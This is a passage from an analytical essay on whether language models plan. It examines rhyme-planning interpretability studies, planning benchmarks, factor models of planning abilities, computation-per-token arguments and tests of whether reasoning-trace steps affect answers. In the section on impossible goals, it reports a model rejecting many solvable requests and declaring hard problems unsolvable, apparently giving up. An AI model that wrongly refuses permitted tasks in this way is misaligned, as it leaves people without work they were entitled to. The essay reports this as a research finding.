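The third claim is closest to what people ordinarily mean by working towards a rhyme, and the groups seem to disagree about it most. Maar and colleagues say that the words before the rhyme suit it in all 23 models they studied. Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign of this in Qwen3, although the 23 models included Qwen3 models.

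Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line alone makes its rhyme more likely. In one example, a model had followed a line about a house of "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", and asked the model to finish what was left. If it still tends to supply an "-ick" word without the first line, the rest of the second line must make that sound more likely. In every model, the right rhyme appeared more often than chance. The rate was much the same for lines written under steering, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which a model wrote in place of a line ending in "sing".

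Hanna and Ameisen took two second lines that a model had written for the same first line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each second line, kept the first line in place, and asked the model to finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than in the normal line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both.

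The steering had changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines differed from the originals earlier than randomly resampled lines did. But on this measure, the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

These results are compatible because "suit" has two meanings. For Maar and colleagues, a line suits a rhyme if the line alone makes that rhyme more likely than chance. For Hanna and Ameisen, the line has to make the rhyme more likely than the original line does, while steering is already pushing the model towards that rhyme. The steering could hide a modest contribution from the line's words. Hanna and Ameisen's method of finding rhyme features also misses many, so the steering may have changed only part of what the model was using.

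In such a case, Chalmers advises banning the unclear word as well. Without "suit", the third claim becomes two claims, and each group has evidence about only one of them. They could find out whether any disagreement remains by running both tests on the same lines from the same models.

Both groups might also accept a middle position. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B sometimes prepares a short phrase, such as "in the night", without preparing the whole line. That could be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test, because the few words just before the end of a line are often the best guide to how it will end. For example, "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light", whatever came before it.

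### A verbal disagreement among optimists

Most of the conflict over couplets is therefore verbal, and it is between researchers who all think language models can plan. Nainani and colleagues found planning in computer code written by the same model that improvised its couplet, and Hanna and Ameisen found it in simple sentences written by Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen apparently knew about Maar and colleagues' work, and vice versa, since each paper thanks people from the other group. Maar and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, but the two papers' abstracts give opposite impressions of how common planning is.

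The clearest case is Ma and Rui's disagreement with Maar and colleagues. Both groups found that a typical Llama model's rhyme depends on the last word of the first line and not on the line break. Maar and colleagues say that such a model plans. Ma and Rui say that it "conditions on" the last word, and they contrast it with Gemma-3-27B. But the last word also literally meets their definition of a causally active planning site. If Ma and Rui also accept the results about the words before the rhyme, which they didn't test, the two groups seem to have no remaining disagreement about the model itself.

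The conflict over Gemma-2-2B is only partly verbal. Different definitions of planning explain much of it, but one couplet can't show that the model never chooses a rhyme word early. Testing more couplets could change Nainani and colleagues' verdict even if they kept the same definition.

This makes it risky to cite these papers in the wider dispute. A sceptic who cites Hanna and Ameisen to show that Maar and colleagues were wrong about "universal" planning would be comparing answers to different questions. An optimist who cites Maar and colleagues as evidence that small models choose their rhyme words before they begin a line would be making the same mistake.

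### One word ahead and many steps ahead

Even if all these researchers agreed that a model had planned its rhyme, Kambhampati could still deny that it can plan in his sense. In the three-block task, each step changes which steps are possible next. A couplet has one target and hardly any such dependencies. Many openings can lead to "rabbit", and a badly chosen word makes the line clumsier without making the rhyme impossible.

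Maar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that Kambhampati's argument, which relies on a model taking a fixed time over each token, applies to planning in hidden activations. But they think a model could use a simpler, heuristic kind of planning, just as people prepare the next words of a sentence despite often being poor at planning in general.

A model that fails to prepare for rhymes may still prepare for other things. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to use information about a word it hasn't written yet. Only the 14B model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in the 4B and 8B models often corrected their mistakes.

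One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so never look ahead. Hanna and Ameisen reply with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a number the model must calculate. Small models often got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could calculate the number without using it to choose the verb before it.

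Maar and colleagues tried a similar task on Gemma-3-27B, asking it how many keys were left after some were lost. The correct answer was "there are 3". When they steered the model towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they wrote "is" for it without steering, it never answered "1". The steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as changing the verb.

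Gemma-2-2B also prepared for later tokens when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, its features for the "1" that would come eight tokens later were already active. After Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

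So a model can prepare for a later token in one kind of text and not in another. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn such abilities separately, starting with those that most improve their predictions in training. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B used different attention heads for rhymes and for answers to questions. If there is no shared mechanism, we can infer little about how a model would stack blocks from its success or failure with a rhyme.

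Research on longer stretches of text doesn't fill the gap. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict up to eight tokens ahead in reasoning traces, and accuracy generally fell with distance. The probes worked at longer distances only in tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern, and success there is hard to interpret for the same reason as with the model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies alone.

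These limits don't count against Corrêa and colleagues' claims about the newest models either, because those models wrote reasoning traces, while the models in the couplet experiments had to write their lines directly.

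## Planning as a graded cluster of abilities

A language model may be able to prepare for a rhyme but unable to solve block-stacking problems, or it may solve those but fail to notice when a task has no solution. Saying only that it can or cannot plan leaves out most of what researchers have found about it. They could instead report how well it does each part of planning: knowing which actions are allowed, tracking their effects, judging which situations are reachable, comparing options, recognising an impossible goal, and checking and revising a plan.

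Several groups already test models in roughly this way, mainly to find out where they go wrong. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and concluded that planning quality "is not a monolithic capability". GPT-5 wrote the best complete plans, but Gemini 3 Pro was better at choosing the next few actions once it had seen the results of earlier ones. A sceptic and an optimist could both accept these findings without agreeing on what "planning" means, so a profile of a model's subcapacities might replace the question of whether it can plan.

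### Games and dogs

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Patience, for example, has no opponent, and ring-a-ring-a-roses has no winner. Games are instead connected by similarities that overlap, like the fibres in a thread.

Planning could be like this too. Four systems might each lack a different one of four abilities: tracking effects, comparing options, recognising impossible goals and revising plans. Any two of the systems would share two abilities, but no ability would belong to all four. All four could still be planners, but no single ability would make them so.

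The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that the properties of a natural kind cluster because something causes them to occur together. Dogs usually have four legs, fur and a keen sense of smell because they share an ancestry and develop in similar ways. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* also describes a rival view, essentialism, which requires every member of a kind to have certain properties.

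A kind is useful for prediction because of the shared cause. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts dogs with things to take from a burning house. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can predict much else about it, but someone who learns that an object is worth saving from a fire can predict little else.

Tests can show whether the abilities involved in planning cluster in language models as Boyd's properties do. If they do, a good score on one ability is a reason to expect good scores on the others. Otherwise, the list is more like the contents of the burning house, and using one word for all of it makes mistakes more likely.

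The proposal also claims both that planning has several components and that each comes in degrees, and either could be true without the other. Height comes in degrees but has no components. Eligibility to be US president has several components, including age and citizenship, but a person either meets each requirement or doesn't. Some things that sceptics require of a planner, such as soundness, are also all-or-nothing. So an optimist who shows that planning has several components has not yet shown that a model can have each one partially.

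### Eight questions about a planning task

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight tasks. It has 130 questions for each task, covering 13 domains, and programs mark the answers. The table applies the tasks to the three-block example from the first section, in which A starts on B and the goal is to put B on C. It also gives the scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview.

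| Task | What the model has to do | Example with three blocks | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | List every action allowed now | Take A off B; pick up C | 25% | 44% |
| Progression | List everything an action makes true or false | After A comes off B, the hand holds A and is no longer empty | 78% | 89% |
| Reachability | Name a fact that can never become true | A is on A | 32% | 66% |
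| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become allowed | Take A off A | 1% | 12% |
| Validation | Find the first disallowed step in a plan | "Pick up B", if the plan starts with it | 62% | 26% |
| Justification | Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | Putting A back on B at the end | 54% | 46% |
| Landmarks | Name a fact that has to become true in every valid plan | The hand holds B | 29% | 56% |
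| Next action | Choose an action that brings the goal one step closer | Take A off B | 55% | 80% |

None of the eight tasks directly tests whether a model recognises an impossible goal. Reachability comes close, because a goal is impossible if part of it can never become true. But a goal can also be impossible when each part is achievable separately. For example, B can be on C, and C can be on B, but not both at once.

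Some of the scores reflect the design of the test as much as the models' abilities. On validation, o1-preview had to give the number of the first disallowed step, and 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, so it may have found the right step and miscounted. On applicability, a model got no credit for an answer that left out even one allowed action. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. Of its 16 correct answers on action reachability, nine were "None" and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on itself or taken off itself, so its 12% score may overstate its ability.

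In the strangest result, DeepSeek R1 listed the allowed actions correctly only 5% of the time. Yet it produced many valid plans for the complete tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and a valid plan contains only allowed actions. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which may have cut R1 off before it finished. Even if a sceptic and an optimist replaced the word "planning" with these eight scores, they would still have to agree on what each score measures.

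### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

Even an accurate profile doesn't determine how often a system will succeed. Suppose a task draws on two abilities, and we score a system on each by subtracting the task's difficulty from the system's ability. A specialist scores 2 for tracking effects and −2 for judging what is reachable, while an all-rounder scores 0 for both. Statisticians often turn such a score, x, into a probability with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives about 0.88 for 2, 0.50 for 0 and 0.12 for −2.

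If strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other, we should add the numbers before converting the total to a probability. Both systems have a total of 0, so both succeed with probability 0.50. If the task requires both abilities, we should multiply the two probabilities. The specialist succeeds with probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and the all-rounder with probability 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25.

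| System | Ability minus difficulty | If strengths compensate | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All-rounder | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Improved specialist | (4, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the specialist has become much better at what it already did well. It now succeeds most of the time if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, but barely more often than before if the task requires both.

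Two people could therefore agree on what "planning" means and on every number in a profile, and still disagree about which system will produce more valid plans. They would be disagreeing about how the abilities combine, and they could settle it by running the systems. Different pairs of abilities may also combine differently. A model that often proposes bad steps can make up for it by catching them, but skill at comparing options will not help a model that is wrong about what its actions do.

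### One planning ability or two

Huang and colleagues, whose agent program appeared in the first section, ran an experiment to find the abilities behind the eight ACPBench Hard scores. If there were only one ability, models would differ in how much of it they had, and questions would differ only in how much of it they required.

They put all 1,040 questions to language models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families, and analysed the right and wrong answers much as psychologists analyse exam results. Their main comparison treated nine models, each tested under three conditions, as 27 test-takers. The table shows how well different statistical models fit the answers, where each model assumes a certain number of underlying abilities, or factors.

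| Statistical model | Loss on held-out answers | Accuracy on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.357 | 0.847 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two factors, strengths compensate | 0.353 | 0.847 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two factors, both required | 0.325 | 0.861 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Four factors, all required | 0.319 | 0.863 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

"Held-out" answers are ones that the statistical model predicted without having seen them. Accuracy is the share of those predictions that were correct, and loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. AIC and BIC are standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower is better for every measure except accuracy.

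Huang and colleagues preferred a model with two factors, both required, which had the best AIC and BIC. Held-out accuracy rose only from 0.847 to 0.861. A model with four factors predicted slightly better still, but it had many more parameters.

The BIC result is fragile because it depends on what counts as the sample. BIC's penalty grows with sample size, and the published figures match a sample of nine, the number of models. With a sample of 27, the number of respondents, BIC would be about 22,660 for one factor and 23,800 for two, so it would favour one factor. AIC and the held-out predictions would still favour two.

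The poor results of the version in which strengths compensate are also less informative than they look. This version adds the two abilities with equal weight on every question, so a language model with abilities of 3 and 1 has the same chance on each question as one with 1 and 3. Only the total matters, which makes this version equivalent to the one-factor model with redundant parameters, so it could hardly have done much better than that model. A fairer version would let landmark questions, for example, depend more on one ability than progression questions do. Without that comparison, the results are some evidence for two abilities but little evidence about whether one can make up for the other.

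Huang and colleagues call one factor operational reasoning. It matters most for applicability, progression and validation, which concern what is allowed and what changes at a particular step. The other, structural enumeration, matters most for the two reachability tasks and landmarks, which require considering many possible situations.

Operational reasoning improved with model size and the use of reasoning traces, but structural enumeration hardly did. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size, estimated ability rose by 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Using a reasoning trace was associated with a gain of 1.81 in operational reasoning and a loss of 0.39 in structural enumeration.

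These are estimates of hidden abilities, and the scores themselves are more encouraging. With a trace, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly, about twice the average for the models tested with traces. The preferred statistical model assumes that every question requires both abilities, so under that model better operational reasoning could explain the improvement.

The researchers also tried to find out why structural questions are hard. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of what was reachable, its score on reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the program had mistakes. This suggests the model was better at using such a list than making one. But the correct list left its landmark score almost unchanged and raised its action reachability score only from 7% to 10%.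 If one missing ability explained all three weaknesses, the list should have helped more widely.

No model in the study had more than 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may have abilities these lacked. They also acknowledge that the benchmark's division of planning into tasks may have helped produce the two factors. Older results from Kokel and colleagues are a reason for caution about the flat trend, because o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on reachability and landmarks. They are different models, so the trace may not explain the whole difference, but the gap shows that scores on structural questions can improve.

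### Recognising that a goal is impossible

A system could be good at finding plans but bad at noticing when none exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, using 50 tasks described in plain English, ten of them impossible. They made most of the impossible tasks by slightly changing possible ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city from a delivery task.

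The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose models without trained reasoning traces because they wanted to test prompting methods that others had designed for such models. When the study appeared in October 2026, all four were far behind the best models, which by then rivalled classical planners on complete plans.

When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, GPT-4o prompted to think step by step did best, solving 31 of the 40 possible tasks (78%). When the models acted one step at a time and a disallowed action ended the attempt, the best result was 16 out of 40. Acting this way need not have been harder, since a model could look up the whole task, work out a plan and then carry it out. It could also request the current state at any point, but the models did this before only 7% of their actions.

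The models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%. Thirteen of those successes came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. GPT-4o recognised three of the ten impossible tasks with the same prompt it had used to score 78% on the possible ones. In 1,440 attempts at possible tasks, the models claimed only once that no plan existed.

Newer models do much better. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on everyday requests in Bangla, such as arranging appointments or sharing out relief supplies. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 99.6% of the 256 impossible requests, and GPT-6 Luna recognised 92%. The 9% figure therefore does not hold for language models in general, whatever "planning" means.

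The same study shows how a high score on this subcapacity can mislead. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 64% of the impossible requests but also rejected 41% of the possible ones. On harder requests, it produced fewer correct plans and recognised more of the impossible cases, seemingly because it gave up more often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also tended to declare that no solution existed when a problem about people's preferences was hard for them. A program that always answered "impossible" would recognise every impossible task, so the score means little without the share of possible tasks rejected.

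Even this subcapacity may consist of several abilities. Sun and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible for different reasons. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. It refused 89% of the tasks that depended on visual evidence it could not access, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 16%. Researchers could keep dividing abilities in this way almost indefinitely, but Boyd's account suggests stopping when the resulting abilities improve and decline together.

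### Weights and thresholds

A sceptic may reply that a profile only postpones the dispute. We still have to decide how much each ability counts and how high a score must be before we can say whether a model plans. On a simple average of the eight ACPBench Hard scores, for example, o1-preview beats the smaller o1-mini by 52% to 50%, but if validation counts double, o1-mini leads by 53% to 49%.

The best reply is that people often don't need the verdict, and when they do, facts about the models can determine some of the weights. Someone who wants a model to find mistakes in plans can look at the validation score and ignore the average. Someone who wants to predict how often a model will produce valid plans can try different weights and keep those that predict best, so a dispute over those weights is about how the models behave.

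Other choices of weight can't be tested this way. Two people might agree about every score and every prediction but still disagree about how much recognising impossible goals should count towards being a planner. That part of the dispute returns, and it is verbal. But it is now much easier to see how little it covers, and neither side can mistake it for a disagreement about how often a model succeeds.

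### The missing procedure

A harder objection to answer is that a list of abilities leaves out whatever uses them. A model might correctly answer every question about the steps of a classical planner's search and still never carry out the search. Kokel and colleagues suggest using models that do well on their tests as parts of a planner, but the surrounding program might then supply the procedure. Kambhampati similarly distinguishes knowing the ingredients of a plan from assembling them.

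*Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) describes a model that did well on parts of a task but failed at the whole. Retrosynthesis means working out how to make a molecule by reasoning back to simpler ingredients. The models translated chemical problems into formal notation in stages, and a planner then tried to solve them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on some of the stages, yet the planner could solve none of the problems Gemini translated. GPT-5.2 succeeded with the same staged method, but no model succeeded when it had to produce the final notation in one go. Since the planner, not the models, did the searching, this is evidence about combining stages of work in general and only indirectly about planning.

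A defender of the profile can add coordination to the list and test it by comparing a model's performance on whole tasks with its performance on the parts. If the model knows which actions are allowed and what they do but keeps producing invalid plans, it probably isn't using that knowledge. DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern, doing much better on whole tasks than its score on listing allowed actions would suggest. The questions about the parts probably failed to measure what it could do.

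This reply works only if researchers keep testing whole tasks, so a profile can't fully replace those tests. It also treats coordination as special among the listed abilities. On Boyd's account, a procedure that draws on all the other abilities could be what makes them occur together. A sceptic who says that language models have the other abilities but lack this procedure is therefore making a claim about what happens inside the models, and that claim is compatible with the profile.

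### Does a thermostat plan a little?

A thermostat has a goal, two actions and a way to detect whether the room is warm enough. If planning comes in degrees, the thermostat seems to plan a little, and so does the lookup table from the section on criteria. Almost any useful machine would then count as a planner. The optimist's claim that language models plan would be true, but no sceptic would have had any reason to deny it.

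The reply is that a score above zero needn't be enough for the word "planner" to apply. Tap water contains some salt, but nobody calls it salty. A system can also have some of the abilities in the cluster without having enough of them to count as a planner. On Boyd's account, a planner would be interesting because its abilities support one another, whereas a thermostat's don't.

How abilities combine matters here too. Suppose a task requires five abilities, and a system has a 90% chance of getting one right and a 10% chance for each of the other four. If the chances are independent, it will succeed about once in 11,000 attempts, so its one strength does almost nothing to make it a planner. If strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in others, the system might do far better, and the objection would have more force.

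No reply of this kind draws a sharp boundary. The recipe program for stacking blocks has some of the abilities in full and others not at all, so it remains a borderline case. But an optimist who says that a model plans to some degree should be ready to say which abilities the model has and how well it uses them together, because otherwise the claim is too weak for a sceptic to reject.

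## Disagreements that remain when the word is removed

The third premise of the "merely verbal" argument was that no further disagreement about the facts explains the opposing verdicts. We can test this premise with Chalmers's method by banning the word "planning". We should also ban "reasoning", because Kambhampati and his opponents often use the two words together and neither is clearer than the other. "Reasoning trace" can stay as a mere label.

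Without using the word "plan", sceptics and optimists would still disagree about at least four things: whether models work out their action sequences or remember them, whether a fixed amount of computation per token rules out solving hard tasks, whether the steps a model writes down produce its answer, and whether a model can find the mistakes in its own work.

### Worked out or remembered

In his 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati conceded that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, has memorised a solution or found it from scratch. Part of the difficulty is that the alternatives are vague. A model that solves a block task might be stringing together action sequences from similar tasks it has seen. It might be applying a general method it has learned for block tasks, such as unstacking everything and rebuilding. Or it might be using the rules in the prompt to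 work out where various actions would lead, and choosing among them. These possibilities would produce different results when researchers change the task.

| Change to the task | Remembered sequences | Remembered method | Worked out from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the names, keep the rules | Large drop | Small drop, if the model still recognises the kind of task | Small drop at most |
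| Keep the names, change a rule | Model follows the old rule | Model fails where the method needs the old rule | Model follows the new rule |
| Invent a new kind of task | Almost no success | Almost no success | About as much success as on familiar tasks of equal difficulty |

Suppose a prompt describes three blocks, changes the usual rule so that the hand can hold two at once, and asks for the shortest plan. A model that works from the rules will leave out "put A down", because the hand no longer has to be empty before it picks up B, whereas a model that strings together familiar sequences will probably include that step.

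Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the same 40 block tasks five times to Qwen 2.5-72B, a model not trained to produce a reasoning trace. Each time, they replaced a larger share of the names for actions and properties with meaningless tokens, in both the rules and the task. The states, permitted actions and shortest solutions stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the names. A program translated the answers back into the original names and checked every step.

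The model solved 27 of the 40 tasks with the ordinary names, 25 when a quarter of the names were replaced, 19 when half were, 15 when three quarters were and 16 when all were. It always gave an answer, and the extra failures were malformed actions and actions the rules did not allow. With only 40 tasks, the small differences between neighbouring scores mean little, and even the margins of error for the first and last scores overlap slightly (52 to 80% and 26 to 55%).

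Both sides can draw on this result. The fall from 67.5% to 40% supports Kambhampati's view that the model's success depends partly on familiar wording. But the model solved 16 tasks without a single meaningful name, so it can't only have been reproducing familiar strings of words. The fall doesn't show why the names helped. They may have helped the model recall solutions or just made the rules easier to read, and some of the malformed actions could be slips in copying strange tokens. The tasks were also easy. In the pool they came from, half needed four steps or fewer, and none needed more than ten.

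Tests on new kinds of task give a clearer result, though so far only for a small model. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 tasks and their solutions, covering ten domains. It then solved 82.9% of new tasks from those domains but none of the 500 tasks from two other domains.

The test tasks in the ten trained domains were new, so the model had not just memorised whole solutions. It seems to have learned something like a method for each domain, but none of these methods carried over to the two untrained domains. The researchers also tried rewarding the model whenever the checker VAL accepted its answer. It then reached its best score on the trained domains in about half the training time, but still solved nothing in the untrained ones. Kambhampati's 2023 prediction that fine-tuning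 would only turn these tasks into retrieval was roughly right for this model.

A much larger model that has learned from thousands of kinds of problem might behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well with random names as with ordinary ones, and Corrêa and colleagues found that some of its successes were in domains it did not recognise. Those successes are hard to explain by remembered sequences, but remembered methods are harder to rule out, since the model may have learned some that are general enough to work in domains it can't name.

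A better test would use randomly invented kinds of task whose rules match nothing in the training data. These tasks would have to be as difficult as the familiar ones, and Debnath and colleagues offer a way to match them. They tested a decades-old formula from automated planning that estimates the length of a solution as if actions never made anything false. Across three domains, the rank correlation between its estimates and the true solution lengths averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the newest models did as well on invented tasks as on familiar ones of the same estimated length, that would be strong evidence against Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis. Corrêa and colleagues would have to reconsider what their results show if the models scored close to zero on the invented tasks.

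### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati also has an argument that does not depend on test scores. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that a system that takes constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Without the banned word, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes.
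2. Some tasks need an amount of computation that grows without limit as the tasks get larger.
3. So a model that answers such a task immediately can't have worked out the answer to every version of it.
4. So the answers it gives are guesses or memories.

The first premise is nearly right. A longer task description leads to somewhat more computation per token, because the model has more text to take into account. But this increase is small compared with the growth in the number of states, which rises from 22 with three blocks to about 105 million with ten.

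The second premise is true of action-sequence tasks in general but not of every kind. The recipe program from the section on criteria needs at most four steps per block, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. Finding a *shortest* solution is much harder, but the sceptics' benchmark accepts any valid one. Much of their evidence therefore comes from tasks for which the premise is false.

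The weakest step is from the third statement to the fourth. If a system can't work out every version of a task, it may still have worked out the small versions it got right. Most people can't multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their heads, but this doesn't show that they merely remember the answer to 12 × 13.

One reply to Kambhampati is that written steps add computation. If a model does at most *c* operations per token and writes *T* tokens, it can do up to *c* × *T* operations before it finishes, so a trace of 10,000 tokens allows a thousand times as many operations as a ten-token answer. The tokens may help even if they carry no information about the task. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps, and the most likely explanation is that the model used the extra computation.

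Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, where they answered that asking for written steps, or training a model on them, changes "the nature of the original prompt/training". That is fair, but it means their argument applies only to models that answer directly, not to GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write long traces.

The group's later work raises a different doubt, about whether models use more computation when a task needs it. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to find routes through mazes and compared the length of their traces with the amount of work a standard search program had to do. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 on mazes like those in training, but 0.02 on another type of maze. The position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues describes a model trained on complicated mazes and then tested on an open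 grid with no walls, where finding a route is trivial. The model often wrote extremely long traces, and in many cases reached the length limit. These were small models with narrow training, but the results show that a long trace gives a model extra computation without showing that the model uses it sensibly.

The other reply is that hard tasks are also hard for classical planners. Debnath and colleagues ran a simple exhaustive search with limited computation, and it failed to solve 37% of their block tasks. It still solved the other 63% by searching. Running out of computation on large tasks therefore doesn't prove that a system relies only on memory, since this can happen to any planner with a time limit.

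This reply leaves one real difference. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but it can finish if given more time and memory. Qwen 2.5-72B answered every task, including those it got wrong. Kambhampati's argument therefore supports a modest conclusion, that promptness is a reason to distrust a direct answer to a large and difficult task. It doesn't show that models with reasoning traces are only remembering, or even that a direct answer to a small task is recalled from memory. How far extra tokens help remains an empirical question. Researchers could test this on tasks that have no simple recipe by limiting the length of a model's trace and checking whether the largest task it can solve grows as they relax the limit.

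### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Bubeck supported his claim that OpenAI's model works like a human by referring readers to a version of its trace. Kambhampati compared a trace to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Changing the content of the trace should usually change the answer if Bubeck is right, but often shouldn't if Kambhampati is right.

The strongest evidence for Kambhampati comes from the maze experiments. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The training data for some models contained only the mazes and their solutions. For others, it also contained a trace for each maze from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each line of the trace recorded a square that the algorithm had added to its list of squares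 to explore or had finished with. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its own correct route but was paired with the trace for a different maze.

| Training data | Correct routes on new mazes of the same type | Correct routes on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions and correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

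The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they found slightly more routes than the models trained on correct traces. After further training that rewarded only correct routes, the shuffled-trace models reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the correct-trace models. Accuracy dipped when the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, and they think this suggests that consistency matters more than meaning.

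These models may still have searched. A trace about a different maze can't help a model solve the one it was given. Mazes of the main type contain no loops, so there is only one route between two squares without doubling back, and a model is very unlikely to guess it. The models must therefore have found the routes in their hidden activations, by search or by some very effective shortcut. The less a trace has to do with the maze, the more of the route-finding must have happened there. The poor results on cave-like mazes suggest that the models did not learn a general search, but that evidence comes from their answers, not their traces.

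Kambhampati's group doesn't make this mistake. It objects to reading traces as explanations, but not to research into how the tokens help the model. In its position paper, the group speculates that these tokens give the model a scaffold for fitting itself to the solutions.

Researchers have also tested large models on mathematics questions. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a trace affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

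score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

The second part matters because a trace may contain the same information twice. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The first drop alone would make the step look almost useless, but the score averages the two drops, giving ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

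Zhao and colleagues classed a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. By this standard, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The widely repeated claim that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal causal effect comes from these figures. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, accuracy hardly changed.

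The same study is also evidence against the view that traces are mere mumbling. Removing the *highest*-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy, so the models were using some of what they had written. Even in the worst of these models, about 40% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. However, the method tests a step by changing its numbers, which works poorly for steps that reason mainly in words.

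In the main experiment of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, without altering the text, and made the model answer. In most traces, a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one, a point they call the commitment boundary. It came 13 to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's traces and 43 to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. Before the boundary, models often settled on a different answer for a while.

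They then checked whether the text before the boundary mattered more, by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's written steps for hard competition problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. These results best support the view that written steps affect the answer, although the researchers had deliberately kept only traces that improved the model's answer. They call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect, but this is a little strong, since corrupting half the numbers in those steps changed more than a quarter of the answers.

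Other recent experiments also suggest that whether the written steps affect the answer depends on the circumstances. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models usually wrote at least one step that lastingly changed the probability of their final answer. When the prompt contained a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, most responses contained no such step; a model that has taken its answer from the hint has little left to work out.

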